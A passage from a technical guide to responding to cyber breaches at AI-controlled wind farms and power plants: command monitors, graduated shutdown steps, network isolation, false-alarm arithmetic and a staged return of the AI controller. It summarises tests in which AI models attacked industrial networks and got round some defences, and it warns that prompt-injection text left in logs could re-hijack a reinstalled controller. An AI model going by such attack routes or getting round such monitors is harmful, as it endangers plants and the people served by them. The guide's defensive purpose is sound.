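The turbine should carry out the whole sequence locally. An AI controller or operator sends one command, "normal stop", and the turbine controller handles the blades, generator and brake. If the network fails halfway through, the stop continues. If the AI sent each step as a separate command, a lost or delayed message could leave the generator disconnected while the blades still take power from the wind. The monitor should therefore refuse commands for individual steps. It should also refuse any new power setpoint until the stop has finished.

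Each step should begin only when a measurement confirms that the previous one is complete. A message that the valves have received the order to close doesn't prove that they are shut. The valve switches and the reverse-power relay provide different kinds of evidence that the valves are closed, so one fault is less likely to affect both. Every wait also needs a time limit and a planned response if time runs out. Otherwise the sequence may stop partway, for example when the relay is waiting for reverse power but the grid is disconnected.

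The equipment that completes the stop needs power that doesn't depend on the machine or the grid. In a wind turbine, each blade needs its own energy store. In a power station, the breaker's trip circuit and the emergency oil pump should not both depend on one battery. The voltage of these supplies can be used as a start permissive, so that a turbine with a weak pitch battery can't start. Before staff work on a supply, as they did at Callide, they should confirm that another one can carry the load.

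Frequent tests find hidden faults in stored energy. Suppose that each blade's battery fails at a rate λ of 10⁻⁵ per hour, or once in about 11 years, and that the rotor needs at least two working blades. If technicians test the batteries every T hours, the average chance that two or more are dead when the turbine needs them is about

(λT)².

This is about 1 in 130 with yearly tests and about 1 in 19,000 with monthly tests. The real improvement would be smaller, because a bad batch or extreme cold can affect all three batteries at once. A turbine can run the test automatically in light wind by feathering one blade at a time, using that blade's own battery.

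Tests also have to be safe if the equipment fails them. At Duvha, the test drove the shaft towards a dangerous speed to find out whether the protection worked. With an electronic trip, technicians can often check most of the circuit at a safe speed by simulating the speed signal or temporarily lowering the threshold, which they must restore afterwards. A mechanical bolt may still need a real overspeed, so operators should first prove that a separate trip can shut the steam valves. The governor modification at Duvha affected only rare conditions, so engineers should repeat the full set of tests after every change to the controls, however small it looks.

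## Responding to a security breach and returning to service

Many security breaches call for a milder response than shutting down. If an intruder has hijacked only the AI controller, staff can disconnect the AI and keep the turbines running. Disconnecting the AI achieves very little, however, if the intruder has altered the controllers that run the turbines.

### A breached AI or breached controllers

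If a breach reaches only the AI, the equipment below it still works as designed. The command monitor still blocks destructive commands, and fallback control can take over because nobody has changed its program. The remaining danger is that the monitor allows a harmful command, such as cutting output to 60% when the grid is short of power.

A breach of the controllers is much worse, because fallback control usually runs on those same controllers. The monitor may be useless too, since an intruder who can rewrite a turbine's control program doesn't need to send the turbine commands. Staff can then rely only on hard-wired protection, equipment they can operate by hand, and any controllers the intruder couldn't reach.

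Three comparisons help to tell the two cases apart:

- Compare each change of setpoint with the monitor's log. If the monitor has no record of the command, it arrived by another route.
- Compare the program in each controller with an approved copy stored offline. A difference that no engineer can explain suggests a breached controller.
- Compare the control-room display with a gauge on the machine. If they disagree, someone may have altered the readings or the display.

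A mismatch is stronger evidence than a match, because an intruder who controls a device may be able to make it return the old program when an engineer asks for a copy.

### The attack on a smaller Polish plant

On 29 December 2025, the day of the attack on Polish wind and solar farms, intruders also attacked a combined heat and power plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, reports that the intruders stopped three of the plant's controllers and locked them with a password, so the operators could not restart or reprogram them. The plant's steam turbine and water treatment system stopped.

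The plant's staff first assumed that a maintenance contractor's engineers, who were working there, had caused the stoppage by mistake, and they reported it only for information. CERT Polska knew of similar events elsewhere, so it investigated the stoppage as a possible attack. The analysis took more than three months and showed that the intruders had come from a breached wind farm, through a private mobile network that the local grid operator uses to communicate with such sites.

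| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 to 25 December | The intruders explore the plant's network, and logs record failed logins and scans |
| 29 December, about 5:30 | The intruders become active again |
| About 7:00 | The attack on the control systems begins to disrupt the plant |
| About 7:30 | The staff start recovery work |
| About 10:10 | The intruders' activity in the plant's network ends |

The staff spent more than two and a half hours repairing the plant while the intruders still had access to it. The intruders could have stopped the controllers again or altered the restored programs. They also made ten network devices unreachable, probably to delay the recovery.

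The staff were wrong about the cause but still restored the plant quickly, and customers lost neither heat nor electricity. If they had waited for a diagnosis, 50,000 people might have lost their heating in midwinter. A good response therefore shouldn't depend on knowing the cause. But the repair would have been much safer if the staff had cut the outside connections first. A plant could adopt a rule that when a controller stops or locks without explanation, staff cut those connections before reloading it.

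An intruder can use maintenance as cover. *Secure Connectivity Principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, notes that plants may switch off some security alarms during maintenance to avoid false alarms. It recommends verifying that the work is legitimate and switching the alarms back on afterwards.

A command monitor between an AI and the controllers would have made no difference in Poland, because the intruders communicated with the controllers directly.

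### Six steps

The table sets out a graduated response for the farm of twelve 5 MW turbines in the earlier example. The costs assume an average output of 24 MW, a price of €70 per megawatt-hour, and an AI controller that adds 1% to the farm's output.

| Step | Evidence that justifies it | Who may order it | Time needed | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Withdraw the AI's permission to write commands | Several impossible commands, or a login from an unknown computer | The monitor, or any operator | Under a second | Very little, if the last setpoint stays safe for a few minutes |
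| 2. Pass to fallback control | The same evidence, or no command before the timer runs out | The monitor, or any operator | Seconds | About €400 a day |
| 3. Cut outside connections | Unexplained logins, scans or changes to network devices; a breach at a connected company | The shift supervisor | Minutes, with a prepared switch | Site visits and a slower response to faults |
| 4. Operate locally | The display disagrees with local gauges, or the SCADA system has been breached | The shift supervisor | Minutes with staff on site, otherwise hours | A crew at the site day and night |
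| 5. Shut down in order | A controller's program has changed without explanation, or someone has disabled the protection system | The plant manager or a named deputy, with notice to the grid operator | About a minute for a turbine, longer for a steam unit | About €40,000 a day |
| 6. Trip | Measured danger, such as overspeed | The protection system, or anyone at an emergency button | Seconds | Lost output and extra wear |

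Withdrawing the AI's permission in step 1 leaves its last setpoint in force, so in step 2 fallback control replaces that setpoint with one that suits present conditions and stays within the grid operator's limit. The AI shouldn't be able to restore its own permission, so step 1 needs a latch that only a person can release.

Staff can skip steps, depending on which systems are compromised. If the controllers are suspect, switching to fallback control would put the turbine under a program that the intruder may have changed. An orderly shutdown carries the same risk because the turbine controller runs it. If the controller doesn't respond correctly, staff have to press an emergency button to open the safety chain, which strains the tower more but doesn't need the controller. A disabled protection system, which was the aim of TRITON, calls for an orderly shutdown even if the machine seems to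 be running perfectly.

Switching an unstaffed wind farm to local control is slow if a technician has to visit each turbine. If each visit takes 20 minutes, twelve turbines take four hours. A single switch at the substation could block remote commands to the whole farm much faster, but it would have to physically disconnect the link that carries them.

Someone on duty at night may hesitate to stop a plant without permission. *When the NCSC Says Act Now, Boards Should Listen*, a summary of NCSC guidance by the British IT company Northdoor, stresses that owners need to decide who has authority to make which decisions, and rehearse this, before a crisis. The third column should therefore name roles that are always staffed, and the company should promise not to punish anyone who acts on the agreed evidence if the alarm proves false.

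Some people will need emergency accounts that bypass normal security controls, for instance to reach a locked controller. NCSC wants any attempt to use such an account to set off the security team's highest alarm.

### Cutting connections without losing the plant

Step 3 involves more than unplugging a cable, because the plant may depend on the connection in ways nobody remembers. In May 2026, CISA announced CI Fortify, an initiative to prepare infrastructure for cyber conflict. According to *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the initiative isn't binding, but CISA tells owners to plan for unreliable communications and for intruders who may already be inside their OT networks.

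Detailed advice followed on 28 July 2026, when CISA (2026) and the Australian Signals Directorate published joint guidance with the FBI and international partners. The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) gives a five-step plan for a fictitious electricity transmission company:

1. Stop remote workers from reaching the OT network.
2. Stop staff on the premises from reaching it remotely.
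3. Cut all connections between OT and other networks.
4. Cut the less important links to other companies' OT networks.
5. Isolate the OT network and its vital systems completely.

The company sets the trigger for each step in advance. The plan is written for human users, so an owner with an AI controller should list the AI's connection in it. Otherwise an agent with its own login might stay connected through the first two steps.

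Under the guidance, owners should remove dependencies on outside services, including shared login servers and time signals. A command monitor needs accurate time because it rejects expired messages. If its clock gains one second a day after the wind farm is isolated, it will be ten seconds ahead after ten days and will reject every target that is valid for ten seconds. An isolated farm therefore needs its own time source.

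The Australian Signals Directorate recommends periodically testing the isolation of all vital systems together, because a test of one system may miss dependencies between them. It also recommends keeping a printed copy of the plan, since staff may not be able to open the electronic one. After isolation, staff should keep checking that no connection has reappeared. Long isolation brings risks, including outdated software and infected USB sticks. The machine that scans the sticks may miss new malware because it no longer receives updates.

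Wind farms are difficult to isolate because their sites are far apart. According to the guidance, complete physical isolation of each site may not be feasible, and owners should treat any line that a telecommunications company provides as potentially hostile and use strong encryption over it. The Polish attack supports this advice because the plant was exposed through a network that its users considered private. Where owners can't isolate a vital system, they should at least be able to rebuild it quickly.

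NCSC describes three ways to isolate a site. The owner can cut every outside connection, cut one service or one company's access, or cut everything except links where hardware enforces the direction of data flow. Cutting one service suits a hijacked AI, because the rest of the farm's communications can continue. But it only works if the network already separates the AI from everything else.

Some data may have to keep flowing, for example if losing it would make operation unsafe. A one-way hardware link can safely send the farm's output readings to the grid operator. It can't carry the operator's limits back to the farm, so an isolated farm needs another way to receive them, such as a telephone call to someone on site.

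### How much time defenders have

The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton ran laboratory tests of how quickly AI models could attack industrial equipment. Townsend (2026), in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, reports that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one scenario, the models moved from a breach at the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes.

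Suppose an operator takes five minutes to notice an alarm, five to reach the supervisor, five to agree on a response and two to carry it out. The total is 17 minutes, which would have been too late even if the alarm had sounded at the moment of the breach.

Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reports that firewalls, divided networks and security software on individual computers slowed the models or flagged unusual activity. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting blocked the remote start of a motor. The models often found another way, so these measures mostly just delayed them. The blocked start is still encouraging for step 4, because it suggests that a local-control setting can stop a remote command after other defences have failed.

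The 16 minutes are a warning rather than a typical figure. Eurasia Review's *The Factory Is Still Running* points out that Booz Allen chose the environment and objectives, didn't name the models, and had people approve every action that could have a physical effect. Nobody has independently repeated the tests.

A better-defended network seems to take longer to attack. The UK AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong protections and had AI models try to take control of part of it. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the faster of the two successful models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, took a median of 15.4 hours. The network had automated protection but no human defenders, who might have used those hours to cut the connection. It also had no industrial equipment, and the models had a different goal from those in the Booz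 Allen tests, so comparing the two times doesn't directly measure how much stronger protection slows an attack.

### Automatic shutdown or a human decision

An attack can take just 16 minutes, which is a reason to let the breach detector shut the plant down by itself. Whether this is wise depends mostly on how many of its alarms are false.

The NCSC dealt with 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure between June 2025 and May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber-Attacks on UK Critical Infrastructure, NCSC Warns*. If we assume these were spread over 10,000 sites, each site would have a 2% chance of an incident in a year. The chance of an OT breach may be lower because many incidents never reach control equipment, although some breaches also go unreported.

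Now suppose a company owns 100 wind farms like the one in the table. Its detector catches 95% of breaches and gives a false alarm at each farm on one day in a thousand. In a year, the company can expect 2 breaches, 1.9 correct alarms and 36.5 false ones. The chance that a given alarm is real is

1.9 / (1.9 + 36.5) ≈ 5%.

False alarms would cost about €1.5 million a year if every alarm shut a wind farm down for a day, but about €15,000 if it only passed control from the AI to the fallback for that day.

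An automatic response is worthwhile if

p × L > (1 − p) × C,

where p is the chance that the alarm is real, C the cost of acting on a false alarm, and L the average loss per breach that an immediate response prevents, compared with waiting for a person. With p at 5%, L has to be about 19 times C. For disconnecting the AI, that is less than €8,000 per breach, which is easy to justify. For a shutdown, it is about €770,000. If only one breach in ten would cause damage during the wait, the damage would have to average €7.7 million. That seems unlikely at a wind farm whose hard-wired trips still work. At a plant where a breach could injure people, money is the wrong measure, and an earlier shutdown may be right.

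The calculation treats the farms separately, but a faulty update to the detector could stop all 100 at once. The grid would lose 2.4 GW, more than twice the automatic backup Great Britain held before the 2019 blackout.

An alarm is more likely to be real if a second, independent piece of evidence confirms it. Suppose that after each alarm the system compares the controllers' programs with the approved copies, and that this check confirms 90% of real breaches and wrongly confirms 1% of false alarms. It would confirm about 1.7 real alarms and 0.4 false ones a year, so a confirmed alarm would be real 82% of the time. Shutting down one farm is then reasonable even if the benefit is small. However, the login alarm and the program mismatch may share a cause. A contractor who updates a controller can trigger both, so the system also needs an up-to-date list of planned work.

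People are slower than the detector but can use information it lacks, such as a phone call from the contractor. They can also accept an innocent explanation too quickly, as happened in Poland.

It makes sense to automate steps 1 and 2, because they cause little disruption and are easy to reverse. Step 3 can be partly automatic, for example by closing remote access while a supervisor decides about the remaining links. A person should decide whether to order a shutdown, but within a time limit. If two independent checks indicate that controllers have been breached and nobody responds within ten minutes, the farm could begin an orderly shutdown by itself, with a limit on how many farms may do so at once. Trips triggered by dangerous measurements stay automatic throughout.

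### How long recovery takes

A small British electricity generator was offline for four days in July 2026 after a cyber attack. The Telegraph first reported the case and linked the attackers to Iran. Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026) reports that the British government confirmed an incident at a "small-scale energy generator". The government had not publicly attributed the attack when Envirotec's *Iran-linked cyber attack reportedly shuts UK energy generator for four days* (2026) appeared in August. The Irish Times reports that an energy department spokesperson said there was never a risk to the wider energy system.

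Press reports describe a gas-fired plant of about 15 MW that runs at times of high demand, according to LevelBlue's *Energy Disruption in UK Critical Infrastructure and the Growing OT Cyber Threat*. At full output for all four days, it would have produced 1,440 MWh, but a plant of this kind would normally produce much less. Neither the operator's name nor how the attackers got in has been published.

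Ynetnews' *Iranian hackers shut UK power plant for four days* cites the Telegraph's report that staff spent the four days restoring the plant. The article doesn't make clear whether they were repairing damage, rebuilding computers or checking carefully before a restart, so it offers little evidence about which response works best. The case does suggest that even a small plant should plan for several days without its normal control system.

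### Conditions for a restart

The connections should stay cut until staff have checked the equipment behind them, because an intruder who can still reach the network may soon compromise a restored controller again.

Restoring service starts with the controller programs, because everything else depends on them. In Poland, the operators reset the controllers to their factory settings and reloaded backups, which shortened the outage but erased the controllers' logs. The manufacturer confirmed that the logs could not be recovered. A plant with spare controllers can avoid choosing between a shorter outage and the logs by loading the backup into a spare and keeping the breached unit as evidence.

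A backup used to restore a controller has to be older than the breach. The intruders at the Polish plant were in its network for 11 days before they stopped the controllers, so a backup from the previous night could have contained their changes. Engineers should keep several generations of each program offline and compare the restored program with the version they last approved.

Next, the staff replace every password and key the intruder could have read, using a computer that was never on the breached network. These include the passwords for suppliers' accounts and the keys the AI uses to sign its commands. If the intruder came through another company's network, changing the plant's passwords won't block that route. CERT Polska advises owners to treat private mobile networks as untrusted and allow only the connections a defined task requires.

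Sensors need checking even if nobody touched them, because an intruder may have changed how the controller interprets their signals. If someone altered a scaling factor so that a turbine's rotor speed read 10% low, the display would show 12.0 revolutions per minute, just below the normal speed, when the rotor was turning at 13.3. A shutdown set at 14.5 in the controller's program would not act until the rotor reached 16.1. A technician can find this error by turning the rotor slowly and comparing the displayed speed with a separate instrument's reading.

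The monitor must then pass a test before any AI command reaches the equipment. Engineers disconnect the actuators and send the monitor bad commands: an impossible value, an expired message, a false signature, and a blade movement without load. They also send good commands to check that it doesn't reject everything. Finally, they simulate a failed sensor and an AI that has stopped sending commands to confirm that fallback control takes over.

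The turbines can now restart under fallback control. The owner should agree the timing with the grid operator, especially if many farms are restarting at the same time, and keep enough staff on site to operate the turbines locally if something was missed.

Engineers return the AI to service last, after reinstalling it from a clean copy. Reinstalling may not be enough if the intruder used prompt injection, because the malicious text could still be in a maintenance log, and a clean model that reads the log may follow the same instructions. Engineers should remove the text, or keep the AI from reading any records written during the breach until someone has reviewed them.

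| Stage | What the AI may do | Minimum time | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Send commands that the monitor checks and records but doesn't pass on | One week | No destructive commands, and an explanation for every refusal |
| Advice | Recommend setpoints to an operator | One week | Operators have reviewed the advice and found no unexplained errors |
| Narrow control | Set power within 5% of the fallback value | Two weeks | No unexplained refusals or differences between sensors |
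| Normal control | Set power within its former limits | No limit | Return to an earlier stage if new evidence of a breach appears |

A week's silent trial at one command every five minutes produces 2,016 commands. If none is destructive, the true rate of destructive commands is probably below 0.15%, provided that the week was typical. The trial would not reveal an instruction that takes effect only in a storm or on a certain date, so the clean copy is still needed. The monitor stays in place after normal control is restored.

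Operators may feel pressure to skip stages, but running without the AI costs little. At €400 a day, four weeks under fallback control would cost the farm about €11,000, less than a third of the cost of a one-day shutdown.
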